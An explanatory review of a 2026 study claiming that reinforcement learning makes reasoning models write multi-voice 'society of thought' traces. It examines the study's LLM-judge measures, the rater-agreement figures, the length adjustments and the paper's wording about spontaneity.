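# Does reinforcement learning spontaneously produce "society of thought" reasoning? The evidence of the 2026 study

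## The claim and the background needed to judge it

A "society of thought" is reasoning text in which a single language model writes as if several people were discussing a problem, with one voice proposing a step and another objecting to it. Kim, Lai and colleagues at Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute named the pattern in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026). They found it much more often in models trained to reason at length than in ordinary chat models. They also trained a small model, rewarding it mainly for correct answers and slightly for correct formatting, and found that the pattern increased. They call this increase spontaneous in their abstract.

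Conversational patterns became more common in that small model, even though the training didn't directly reward them. But the model had already learned to predict a great deal of human writing, almost certainly including conversation, and reinforcement learning works largely by making a model write more often what it already writes sometimes. The increase therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning created the patterns from nothing.

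Two further experiments bear on the separate question of whether the conversational form itself improves reasoning. In one, fine-tuning on written dialogues made later training faster. In the other, strengthening one conversational feature inside another small model doubled its accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train the network to make this prediction on an enormous body of text. The resulting base model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or three more questions, since real documents do both.

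Developers usually train the base model further on examples of requests and good replies. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests but hasn't been trained to reason at length before answering. A reasoning model has been trained to do so, largely by reinforcement learning. The reasoning it writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

The study's main comparisons involve two families of models, each with an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model derived from the same base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek built the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base. In the other family, the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model QwQ-32B come from Qwen-2.5-32B. A difference between the two derived models may come from something one gained or something the other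 lost, and finding out which requires examining their base model.

A reasoning trace may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* gives several reasons for caution. Chains of thought began as a prompting technique in 2022, when people found that models solved simple logic and mathematics problems better if shown written-out reasoning or told to think step by step. From OpenAI's o1 in 2024 onward, developers trained models to do this without being prompted. Accuracy rose, but Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points out that the text need not match what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be deleted without harm. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. In 2025, a team from Northeastern University and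 the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in traces from openly available reasoning models had minimal causal effect on the answers.

The traces can still be useful as evidence, but a trace can read like a debate even if the debate didn't produce the answer. Kim and colleagues argue that the conversational structure is more than style, and they ran the steering experiment partly to support that claim.

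### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Most of the study's own training used Countdown, a number puzzle. The player must combine a few given numbers to reach a target, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and parentheses, and using each number at most once. In the paper's example, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Solutions usually take some trial and error to find but are quick to check, which makes the puzzle convenient for reinforcement learning.

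During training, the model receives a puzzle and writes a trace and an answer, and an automatic check assigns a reward. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a correct answer added 0.9 to the reward, and putting the working and the final answer inside the required tags added 0.1. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that text with a higher reward than expected becomes more likely and text with a lower one becomes less likely. Kim and colleagues repeated this cycle with new puzzles for 250 steps.

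This check covers only the answer and the tags, not the quality of individual sentences in the trace. Training therefore reinforces whatever tends to appear in successful attempts, whether or not it helped.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a model objects to its own working in 2 of every 100 attempts, and that half of those attempts succeed, compared with a tenth of the other 98. Every 100 attempts would then produce about 1 correct answer with an objection and 9.8 without. Retraining the model to imitate its correct attempts would raise the share with an objection from 2% to about 9%, and a second round would raise it to about a third. If the model never objected to its own working at the start, the share would stay at zero.

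In real algorithms, an adjustment that favours one phrase also changes the odds of others, and the model can combine old pieces into something it had never written as a whole. Still, a model has to produce a behaviour at least occasionally before a reward can strengthen it. One would therefore expect a habit that was rare at the start to rise steeply during training, so a steep rise alone cannot show that the habit is new.

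### What the authors mean by a society of thought

Kim and colleagues define "society of thought" as "text generation that simulates social exchange among multiple perspectives". Under their definition, the exchange is meant to make the ideas under consideration more diverse by putting the perspectives into competing conversational roles. A human or machine reader can check whether a trace has the form of such an exchange by looking for questions and replies, changes of viewpoint and disagreements. It is harder to show that the exchange serves its purpose, because that requires evidence that it widens the range of ideas and that the wider range leads to better answers.

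In a chemistry example from the paper, DeepSeek-R1 was working through a multi-step synthesis when it corrected an assumption with the words "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene". A little later it raised another possibility and called it unlikely. Such a trace is continuous text written by one model, with no speaker labels, so any voices in it are ones a reader has picked out.

This distinguishes the phenomenon from multi-agent debate, an older technique in which engineers run several models, or several copies of one, and prompt them to criticise one another's answers. The engineers decide how many participants there are, and each contribution comes from an identifiable source. Kim and colleagues propose that similar exchanges occur within the output of a single model that nobody set up to debate. They take no position on whether such a trace is a conversation among simulated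 people or one simulated mind imagining a conversation, and they doubt that the distinction is clear even for humans.

The doubt comes from the literature the study draws on. In *The Enigma of Reason*, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved primarily as a social process, through argument between people who see things differently. The Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin described thought as an internalised conversation among several perspectives. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held in *Society of Mind* that intelligence emerges from many interacting agents, and the term "society of thought" echoes that title. The study also cites research suggesting that varied viewpoints help human teams solve problems, especially where members sincerely disagree. In that research, variety in extraversion and neuroticism tends to help a team, while variety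 in conscientiousness tends to hurt it. Evans opened a Montreal workshop in March 2026 with a talk named after the paper. According to Samiei's (2026) summary in *Social Reasoning and the Ecology of Thought*, he argued that people almost never build understanding from scratch and that knowing is inherently social.

These ideas give a reason to look for dialogue in reasoning traces, but they are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a language model. Human reasoning may well have developed from argument, but a base model is trained on a vast amount of text that includes people arguing. It could learn the form of an argument by predicting that text, before any reinforcement learning.

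### Three meanings of "spontaneous"

The disagreement over this study is partly about the word "spontaneous", which can mean that the behaviour was unrewarded, unprompted, or new to the model. Each of these meanings calls for different evidence.

*Unrewarded* means that the training signal does not reward the behaviour itself. This sense is closest to the authors' own explanation that conversational behaviours appeared "without any explicit training signal for dialogue structure". The reward covered only the answer and the format, so the behaviours were unrewarded in this sense. They could still be rewarded indirectly, as the authors propose. If self-questioning leads to more correct answers, then a reward for correct answers will also favour self-questioning.

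*Unprompted* means that the instructions did not ask for the behaviour. The Countdown prompt gave the numbers, the target and the rules, and told the model to show its work in one pair of tags and its answer in another. It did not mention characters, dialogue or debate. The request to show work does invite a trace of some kind, perhaps one that resembles people working aloud, but it leaves the style open. The term applies only to the run in which the base model went straight into reinforcement learning. In a separate condition, the authors first trained models on dialogues between named personas, which supplied the conversational style.

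*New* means that the base model did not already produce the behaviour before reinforcement learning began. To establish this, one has to let the base model attempt many puzzles before that training and count how often the behaviour appears. A handful of samples would miss a behaviour that shows up once in a thousand attempts. The reward and the prompt cannot establish whether the behaviour is new.

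There is also an awkward middle case, in which a base model sometimes asks itself questions and writes "but wait" without ever keeping up an exchange between two recognisable voices. If training then produced such an exchange, it would be a new arrangement of behaviours the model already had.

There is good reason to expect that a language model learns at least the parts of "society of thought" reasoning from conversations in its training text, before any reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues describe SlimPajama, a large general-purpose corpus of the sort developers use to train language models from scratch, as a mixture of conversational and non-conversational text. The small model in their experiment, Qwen-2.5-3B, was not trained on SlimPajama, but it would be unusual for a general-purpose model's training text to contain no conversation at all.

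The study's wording moves between these senses. The abstract says that base models "spontaneously increase" conversational behaviours, which implies that the behaviours were already present to some degree. The introduction says that the base model "can spontaneously develop" them. The discussion says that "social reasoning emerges autonomously through RL" (reinforcement learning), and contrasts this with human supervision and fine-tuning. All three phrases are defensible if "spontaneous" means unrewarded and unprompted. Readers could take the last phrase to mean that reinforcement learning created the behaviour, but the reward and the prompt cannot show that.

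### Publication and reception

Kim and colleagues posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 15 January 2026. Evans presented the work on 3 March at *Live Paper Reading*, an online event hosted by Comet. In its notice for the event, Comet described the paper as "currently under review for Nature".

The paper later appeared in the listings of the July 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It was probably a workshop paper, though the evidence is indirect. The list of accepted papers that Google (2026) published for the conference includes others by Scherrer, Lai and Evans but not this one. In Hugging Face's *ICML 2026*, an index that David Bellamy compiled from the conference site, main-conference papers have "poster" in their web addresses, but this paper's address does not. Workshops accounted for 4,943 of the 10,815 papers in that index. Workshops usually review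 submissions more lightly than the main conference does.

The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* exists in at least three versions. The one in the arXiv PDF has the phrase "spontaneously increase", while those in the ICML listing and on the arXiv record have only "increase". The arXiv record's abstract dates from the original January submission, so the shorter wording is not a correction made between January and July. This shorter version also omits "substantially" before "accelerates" and the comparison with models fine-tuned on monologues. The third version, on Google Research's page for the paper, does not mention base models increasing these behaviours, and its sentence on reinforcement learning covers only the benefit of training on dialogues first.

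Press coverage mostly followed the PDF. The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"* quotes "spontaneously increase" and puts the result under a heading stating that reinforcement learning produces social reasoning without explicit training. It also reports that the authors decline to choose between a simulated group and a single simulated mind.

Clark went further in *Import AI 444*, a newsletter issue from February 2026, writing that the personas "emerge as a consequence of training models through RL". As evidence, he said that the results do not show up in "base pre-trained models like DeepSeek v3". But the DeepSeek-V3 in the study is the instruction-tuned model. Its mostly single-voiced traces are weak evidence of how DeepSeek-V3-Base would write, and whether the personas were new depends on the base model's behaviour.

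Clark also connected the paper with a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who argued that language models are best understood as simulators, because in learning to predict text they learn to imitate whatever produces it. If Janus is right, the ability to write in several voices comes from the first stage of training, before any reward for correct answers. Reinforcement learning would then mostly affect how often the model uses that ability.

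## How the study measures conversation in a reasoning trace

Testing whether training makes a model write in several voices more often requires counting the voices, but a reasoning trace has no speaker labels. Kim and colleagues therefore used an LLM judge, a language model that labels or counts features of another model's text. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the conversational behaviours, social roles and problem-solving habits in each trace. Under a separate prompt, it also divided the trace among "perspectives" and gave each one a personality and a field of expertise.

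### Behaviours and social roles

The prompt defines four conversational behaviours. Question and answering means a question is "posed and later answered, as in conversations", such as "Let's try X...? This gives us Y". A perspective shift is a move to "a different idea, viewpoint, assumption, or approach". Conflict of perspectives means "disagreement, correction, or tension with another perspective", as in "Wait, that can't be right...". Reconciliation brings conflicting views together, as in "So perhaps both are true if...". The judge returns a whole number for each behaviour. To compare models, the authors count a behaviour as present in a trace only if it appears more than once.

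The social roles come from a scheme that the sociologist Robert Bales published in 1950 for recording what people do in small groups. Kim and colleagues sort its twelve categories into four groups. The asking roles are asking for orientation (roughly, information), for an opinion or for a suggestion, and the giving roles are giving any of these. The positive roles are agreeing, showing solidarity and releasing tension. The negative roles are disagreeing, showing tension and showing antagonism.

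Bales's scheme is meant for interaction between people, and some of its categories become very broad when applied to a solver working alone. Giving an opinion includes analysis, and showing tension includes expressing uncertainty, so a solver who admits to being unsure is counted as taking a negative emotional role. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, the judge found an average of 3.8 instances of tension and 2.6 of disagreement per trace, and almost no antagonism, so more than half of the "negative" total may be little more than hesitation. The judge also sometimes scored the subject matter instead of the interaction. For example, when the task was to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge marked the candidate "I hurled my hatred into the fiery blaze" as antagonism.

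The study takes its definitions of the four cognitive behaviours from Gandhi and colleagues' *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). Verification means explicitly checking the current result against the target. Backtracking means realising that a path won't work and going back to try another. Subgoal setting means breaking a problem into intermediate goals, and backward chaining means starting from the target and working backwards. Several of the prompt's examples are about number puzzles, such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22".

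### From behaviours to voices

The definition of a perspective is much looser: "a distinct cognitive perspective or reasoning role within the text". The prompt lists possible signs of a perspective, including words such as "but", "wait", "actually" and "let me check", a change from calculation to verification or error correction, a move between subproblems, and differences in knowledge or personality. The judge is instructed to treat "each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives".

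The judge then fills in a ten-item personality questionnaire, the BFI-10, for each perspective. Two items measure each of the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The items for agreeableness are "is generally trusting" and "tends to find fault with others". The judge answers on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and briefly describes the perspective's expertise. Finally, it assigns each stretch of the trace, in order, to a perspective.

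The study uses these answers to measure how much the perspectives in a trace differ. If a trace has N perspectives and vᵢ is perspective i's score on a trait, the diversity for that trait is the standard deviation, √[(1/N) Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²], where v̄ is the average score. For expertise, another model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and diversity reflects how far the vectors lie from their centre. A trace with only one perspective scores zero on both measures.

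One example is DeepSeek-R1's trace for a chemistry question about the number of chemically distinct hydrogen atoms in the final product of a four-step synthesis. Gemini found five perspectives in the trace: a planner, an "associative expert" who recalls similar reactions, a builder who tries to picture and name the molecules, a "critical verifier" who rechecks assumptions, and a pragmatist who keeps the answer options in mind. Their agreeableness scores were 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3, with the verifier scoring 1. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.1.

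The opening passage, which restates the question and works through the names of the starting materials, is attributed to the planner. The verifier first appears at "Cyclohexa-1,3-diene is not aromatic; it's a simple diene". The associative expert's passage begins "I recall that compounds like this are used in Diels-Alder reactions", a standard way of joining two molecules into a ring. The published part of the trace continues for more than fifty turns. The eight that open with "But" are all attributed to the verifier. Some of these challenge an earlier step, while others only continue the working, such as "But with two equivalents, likely two additions", which scored one perspective shift and one conflict of perspectives. The planner's opening passage also scored a shift and a conflict, before any other voice had appeared.

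A smaller problem is that the judge identifies each turn by copying its first ten words, and two proposals in the sentence-rewriting trace begin with the same ten. This is probably why a long stretch of that trace appears twice in the published annotation, the second time as a single turn by one voice. The repetition would distort the division into voices but not the counts of behaviours, because the judge counts those over the whole trace.

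### Agreement between raters

The authors checked whether other raters would get similar counts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and one human rater scored 80 traces, 30 from the general set of reasoning problems and 50 from the small model's Countdown training.

Kim and colleagues report agreement as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the traces rather than disagreement between the raters. It is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their scores for the same trace are no more alike than their scores for different traces. For two raters, the version used in the study, ICC(3,1), equals (B − E)/(B + E). B measures how much the scores vary from trace to trace, and E measures the disagreement that remains after allowing for one rater's general tendency to count higher.

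| What the raters counted | Gemini and GPT-5.2 | Gemini and the human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answering | .86 | .63 |
| Perspective shift | .85 | .74 |
| Conflict of perspectives | .91 | .86 |
| Reconciliation | .80 | .66 |
| Asking | .94 | .84 |
| Giving | .86 | .67 |
| Positive roles | .94 | .87 |
| Negative roles | .84 | .78 |
| Verification | .995 | .98 |
| Backtracking | .83 | .92 |
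| Subgoal setting | .81 | .56 |
| Backward chaining | .76 | .58 |

These figures are respectable and show that the judge isn't scoring at random. Agreement was good in both comparisons on conflict of perspectives, the measure that matters most to the idea of an internal debate. But Gemini agreed more closely with GPT-5.2 than with the human rater on eleven of the twelve measures, and with only one human rater, we can't tell how closely two people would agree. Long traces also contain more of nearly everything, which probably makes agreement on raw counts easier.

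In its usual form, ICC(3,1) also ignores a constant gap between raters. If one rater counts 1, 3 and 5 conflicts in three traces and another counts 3, 5 and 7, the coefficient is 1. Yet under the study's yes-or-no rule, the first trace shows conflict for the second rater but not for the first. High coefficients are therefore better evidence that the judge ranks traces consistently than that its absolute counts are right.

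These figures all concern counts of behaviours. The authors report no second rater for the number of perspectives in a model's trace or for their personalities. They checked the perspectives in a different way.

### The test on human debates

The Intelligence Squared Debates Corpus contains transcripts of 1,196 human debates with two to eight participants. Kim and colleagues removed the speaker labels, merged each transcript into a single block of text and gave it to the judge. They then compared the judge's answers with the true speakers.

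The judge's count of speakers had a Spearman correlation of .86 with the true number, and its count of turns had a correlation of .89. This statistic compares rank orders. It is 1 if the judge puts the debates in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. The judge attributed 82% of the words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. The average is 73% when these results are weighted by how often the judge found each number of perspectives in model traces.

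To calculate the percentages, the authors had to match the judge's anonymous perspectives to real people, and they used whichever one-to-one matching gave the most agreement. With two speakers and two perspectives, even random attribution would score at least 50% this way, but all the results were well above the random baseline that the authors plot. The authors also checked the judge's inferences about expertise, and the diversity it inferred correlated at .55 with the diversity in the debaters' published biographies.

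The study had no comparable check on personality. A detailed and mostly favourable review on the forum LessWrong, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, calls the debate result strong validation for identifying perspectives, the expertise result moderately convincing, and the personality scores interesting but in no way definitive.

The authors also looked for variety without asking the judge to find voices. They fed traces from four models into Llama-3.1-8B and recorded which of its internal features became active. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that tends to correspond to a recognisable pattern in text. DeepSeek-R1's traces activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. This supports the view that those traces are more varied in content and tone, but it doesn't show that the variety belongs to separate voices, since one writer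 can also change tone.

### Self-correction scored as conversation

Suppose a student working alone on the Countdown puzzle with 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32 writes: "Let's try 30 × 4? That gives 120. Wait, that can't be right. What if I subtract first? Then 30 − 25 is 5, plus 3 is 8, times 4 is 32." Under the study's definitions, this contains two questions with answers, a perspective shift and a conflict of perspectives. It also contains "wait" and a move from calculating to checking, which the prompt lists as signs of a new perspective. The judge could reasonably report two voices even though one student wrote the whole text.

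The main objection to the measure is that searching for an answer and correcting mistakes may be enough to score as a conversation. The study's own annotated examples give this objection some support. In DeepSeek-V3's trace for the sentence-rewriting task, the judge found only one perspective but still counted two perspective shifts, one conflict of perspectives and one reconciliation.

The debate test can't settle the matter. Every text in it had at least two real speakers, so it shows how well the judge tells real speakers apart but not how often it finds speakers who aren't there. The test does count against an extreme version of the objection, that the judge treats every "but" or self-correction as a new speaker. Debaters do both all the time, so such a judge would probably have ranked the debates badly. Still, a rank correlation would not reveal a judge that counted one speaker too many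 in every text. The judge did find a single voice in some model traces, but the objection predicts that too, because those traces were tidy explanations with little visible searching.

A better test would use text by one person who is visibly struggling, such as the transcripts psychologists have long collected of people thinking aloud while they solve problems. If the judge counted one perspective in most of these transcripts and several in DeepSeek-R1's traces, the objection would be much weaker. If it counted four or five in both, "society of thought" would describe ordinary solitary problem-solving just as well.

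The same difficulty arises between conversational and cognitive behaviours. A perspective shift is a move to a different approach, and backtracking is going back to try one. Conflict of perspectives includes correction, and verification is how a solver discovers that something needs correcting. In the chemistry trace, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a name for a compound, put a question mark after it and wrote "No". That line scored as an answered question, a conflict of perspectives, a request for orientation, a disagreement, a show of tension, a verification and a backtrack. In a Countdown trace from step 120 of the reinforcement learning run, four failed sums by one voice scored as four conflicts and four verifications.

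Some of the association the authors find between conversation and both verification and backtracking comes from the definitions, because measures that count the same sentences rise and fall together whatever the cause. The definitions overlap only partly, since a solver can check a sum without any hint of dialogue, and agreement ("Yes, that makes sense" in the chemistry trace) has no obvious counterpart among the cognitive behaviours.

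The personality scores probably have the same problem. Once the judge has put the corrections in one perspective and the calculations in another, the two will almost certainly score differently on the questionnaire. A perspective made up of corrections fits the item "tends to find fault with others" and so scores low on agreeableness, while one made up of doubtful passages fits "gets nervous easily" and scores high on neuroticism. Conscientiousness depends on whether a perspective is lazy and whether it "does a thorough job", so most careful working would score high.

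Kim and colleagues would perhaps accept much of this, since they don't take a side on whether a trace reflects a simulated group or a single simulated mind. If human thought is an internalised conversation, as Bakhtin held, then the student who mutters "wait, that can't be right" is having a conversation, and the judge is right to count it as one.

That is a consistent position, but it makes the finding less distinctive. If every self-correction counts as a small conversation, then finding that reasoning models converse more is close to finding that they check and revise their work more, which researchers already knew. It also leaves open whether the conversational form adds anything to the checking, and the study's argument depends on this. The LessWrong reviewer is friendlier to the study but makes a similar point, being convinced that it measures something real but not that anyone knows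 exactly what that is.

### What a trace reveals about the computation behind it

Even a perfect count of voices would describe only the text. *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* gives three accounts of what may be happening inside the model, all of which fit the evidence. The model may have learned that certain patterns of speech help with reasoning, and repeat them. It may have internal representations of several reasoning characters that exchange something like ideas. Or it may form hypotheses and strategies internally, and combining them into one stream of text happens to produce something that reads like a discussion. A judge that sees only the trace would give the same scores in all three cases.

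The faithfulness of a trace is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains that faithfulness is hard to measure because the real process may be extremely complex, which leaves nothing simple to compare the trace with. The paper therefore uses a narrower test, following earlier work by Turpin and colleagues. The experimenters add a cue to the prompt that influences the model's answer, such as a hint that the user favours one option, and check whether the trace mentions that influence.

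Results from such tests vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews them and reports that three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the test used only hints that invite the model to agree with the user. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints, and the model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. How reliably a single model's trace reveals an influence can therefore depend heavily on the kind of influence.

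The worry about "society of thought" is that a trace may include a debate that didn't affect the answer, but these tests concern what a trace leaves out. A method described in *Lie to Me* comes closer to addressing that worry. Researchers have cut short the traces of Anthropic's Claude models, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them to measure how much the answers depend on the written reasoning.

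Paraphrase would be an especially suitable test here. One could take a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 seems to argue with itself, rewrite it in a single calm voice with every step and correction intact, and let the model finish from there. If accuracy stayed the same, the conversational wording would not be contributing to it, at least by that stage of the trace. Kim and colleagues didn't run this test. Their steering experiment changes the model's activations, which alters the content of the reasoning as well as its style.

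Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object even to the terms "reasoning trace" and "thinking trace". They argue that these terms imply that the text resembles the steps a human would take and shows the user the model's thinking. They consider this dangerous because it confuses people about what the models are and leads to questionable research. Filling in personality questionnaires for parts of a trace goes well beyond the usage they criticise. The study uses both "perspectives" and "personas", and its discussion includes the sentence "Most R1 reasoning personas were surprisingly disciplined and hard-working!" The LessWrong review is therefore mistaken when it credits the study with avoiding such implications by using the first word and not the second.

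The counts of behaviours are less vulnerable to this criticism than the personality scores. A reader can check whether a trace contains a question, a correction or the word "wait", but can't use the trace to settle whether "gets nervous easily" describes a paragraph about norbornadiene.

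## Comparing finished reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones

The study's broadest evidence comes from models whose developers had already finished training them. Kim and colleagues gave the same 8,262 problems to six models and had the judge score the traces. Two, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, are reasoning models. The other four are instruction-tuned: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, and two Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters.

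More than half of the problems (4,436) come from BigBench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks that range from evaluating Boolean expressions to spotting fallacies. There are also 1,145 hard mathematics problems, 1,015 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test, 710 puzzles such as murder mysteries, 524 instruction-following tests and 432 advanced general-knowledge questions. Every model was prompted to reason step by step inside tags before answering, so the instruction-tuned models wrote traces too.

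The most important comparisons are R1 with V3 and QwQ with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Each pair shares a base model, so the two models don't differ in size or original training text. Size seems to matter little anyway, since all four instruction-tuned models, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, showed conversational behaviours much less often than the reasoning models.

### What the regression compares

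For each behaviour, the authors fitted an equation of this form:

Y = β(model) + γ log(length) + μ(problem) + error

Y is 1 if a trace shows the behaviour more than once and 0 otherwise. Each problem has its own constant, μ, which accounts for whatever makes that problem easy, hard or unusual for every model, so the equation compares models on the same problem. The length term adjusts for the number of words in the trace, on the assumption that each doubling of length changes the chance of seeing the behaviour by the same amount.

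β is the difference that remains between a reasoning model and its instruction-tuned partner. A value of 0.345 means that the reasoning model's trace is 34.5 percentage points more likely to show the behaviour at least twice.

| Behaviour or role | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answering | +0.345 | +0.459 |
| Perspective shift | +0.213 | +0.378 |
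| Conflict of perspectives | +0.012 | +0.293 |
| Reconciliation | +0.191 | +0.344 |
| Asking | +0.189 | +0.200 |
| Giving | −0.009 | −0.008 |
| Positive roles | +0.278 | +0.312 |
| Negative roles | +0.162 | +0.450 |

Most of these differences are large, and with thousands of problems the statistical uncertainty is small. But that uncertainty reflects only variation between problems. The study compared just two pairs of models, so another reasoning model could easily differ from the two tested.

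### The missing result for conflict

R1 showed no clear increase in conflict of perspectives. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.027 (p = 0.127), so the data are compatible with no difference. The main text lists R1's increases in the other three conversational behaviours and QwQ's in all four, but it leaves out this result, which appears only in a supplementary table.

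This omission is important because the idea of an internal debate depends most on conflict. R1 is also the study's leading example, and the paper illustrates its argument with R1 traces that contain internal disagreement and V3 traces that don't.

R1's traces contain more conflict than V3's, with an average of 3.19 instances per trace against 1.50. But R1's traces are also much longer, and length accounts for nearly all of the extra conflict in the regression. QwQ averages 5.27 instances per trace against 0.97 for its instruction-tuned counterpart, and most of that gap remains after adjusting for length.

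After the adjustment, however, R1's traces are still more likely than V3's to contain negative social roles. R1 averages 2.56 disagreements per trace, against 0.49 for V3. But the regression combines disagreement with tension, where the gap is wider (3.82 instances against 0.14), so it's unclear whether a difference in disagreement alone would have remained after the adjustment.

The averages also count against the statement in the paper's discussion that these patterns "rarely occur in non-reasoning models". V3's average trace contains about three question-and-answer exchanges and one and a half conflicts. Using Bales's categories, however, the same judge found that V3 asks for information, an opinion or a suggestion only about once in a hundred traces. The two scores are compatible because the judge's definition of question and answering includes trying something and reporting the result.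 Asking is therefore the cleaner contrast between the two models, and R1 does it more than three times per trace.

### Length is also a product of training

The 2026 study adjusted for length to show that reasoning models don't score higher merely because they write more. The worry is reasonable, but training can change how much a model writes, whereas it doesn't change the difficulty of a problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that traces grew steadily longer as R1-Zero, an earlier model, was trained by reinforcement learning alone.

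If training teaches a model to object to its first answer and try again, and this lengthens its traces, then adjusting for length would remove part of the effect the comparison is meant to measure. R1's near-zero figure for conflict could therefore understate what training did, because some of the added length may consist of conflict.

V3 probably writes few traces as long as R1's usual ones, and it may write those few when it gets stuck on a problem and keeps correcting itself. If so, comparing them with ordinary R1 traces would make R1 look less distinctive than it is.

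The adjustment can also remove too little. If conversational behaviours accumulate as a trace goes on, a trace four times as long should contain four times as many. The judge's counts allow a rough check. R1's traces average 58 instances of giving information, opinions or suggestions, and V3's average about 15. For every 100 such statements, R1's traces contain about 12 question-and-answer exchanges, 6 perspective shifts and 5.5 conflicts, while V3's contain about 21, 7 and 10. By this measure, V3's traces are at least as dense in conversational behaviours as R1's.

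For QwQ, the same calculation gives about 9 shifts and 9 conflicts per 100 statements, compared with 6 and 8 for its instruction-tuned counterpart. Agreement, tension and asking are still much more frequent in both reasoning models, however one counts.

The reasoning models' traces therefore clearly contain more conversation in total. Whether they are more conversational for their length depends on the behaviour, the model and the method used to adjust for length. Neither method shows an increase in conflict for R1.

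### Harder problems

Kim and colleagues also found more conversational behaviour when R1 worked on harder problems. They measured difficulty by having Gemini rate each problem from 1 to 7 and by counting how many of the four instruction-tuned models got it wrong. The two measures were moderately correlated (.53). Almost every behaviour and role was more common on harder problems by both measures, except giving information and giving opinions.

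At one extreme, traces on the GPQA questions that experts consider the most reliable average about seven perspective shifts and six to seven conflicts. At the other, traces on Boolean expressions average one and a half shifts and half a conflict.

The pattern is less consistent in the middle of the range. Gemini rated a set of logical deduction puzzles the easiest of all, at 1.08, yet traces on them average 3.8 shifts and 3.1 conflicts. That is nearly as many conflicts as on hard probability problems, which Gemini rated 4.13. The paper's main text still gives "basic logical deduction" as an example of a task with minimal dialogue.

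The 2026 study takes the overall pattern as a sign that R1 uses conversation when a problem requires it. But the comparisons use plain averages that aren't adjusted for length, and Guo and colleagues say that R1 uses more tokens on complex tasks. A longer attempt at a harder problem will usually include more failed ideas and more corrections. One would expect the same from a student working alone, so the result is no better evidence for a simulated group than for a single solver having trouble.

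### Personality and expertise

The authors also compared how much the perspectives within a trace varied in personality and expertise, adjusting for the number of perspectives.

| Diversity within a trace | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | +0.567 | +0.825 |
| Agreeableness | +0.297 | +0.490 |
| Openness | +0.110 | +0.268 |
| Extraversion | +0.103 | +0.253 |
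| Conscientiousness | −0.291 | −0.402 |
| Expertise | +0.179 | +0.250 |

The perspectives in a reasoning model's trace differ more in four of the five personality traits than those in an instruction-tuned model's trace, but are more alike in conscientiousness. Kim and colleagues note that this mix resembles one that tends to help human teams, and suggest that reasoning models may have developed a productive mix too.

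The resemblance is real but loose, since extraversion, one of the two traits that the team research singles out as helpful, shows the smallest increase in both pairs. Neuroticism and agreeableness show the largest increases, as one would expect if the judge is only separating doubtful passages and corrections from the rest of the reasoning.

The drop in conscientiousness also fits this explanation. One careful solver who sometimes hesitates and sometimes objects would look like several hard-working characters with different temperaments. This would produce the study's pattern without any mixture of personalities.

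Expertise is a better test because the debate transcripts gave some independent support to the judge's assessments of it. But the judge will still produce three descriptions of expertise for a trace that recalls a reaction, calculates a formula and then weighs the answer options. The result is therefore decent evidence that reasoning models do more kinds of work within a trace, but weaker evidence that different characters do that work.

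### Which behaviours go with correct answers

None of these differences shows that conversation makes the models more accurate. To examine that, the study used a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions fitted together so that the outcome of one can be a predictor in another. It compared R1 and QwQ, as one group, with the four instruction-tuned models on the 7,738 problems whose answers were easy to mark.

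The method divides the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy among several paths. The effect that passes through a behaviour is the number of extra instances the reasoning models write per trace, multiplied by the change in accuracy associated with each extra instance. For question and answering, the reasoning models write 4.013 more instances per trace, and each is associated with a rise of 0.009 in the probability of a correct answer, so the effect is 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points.

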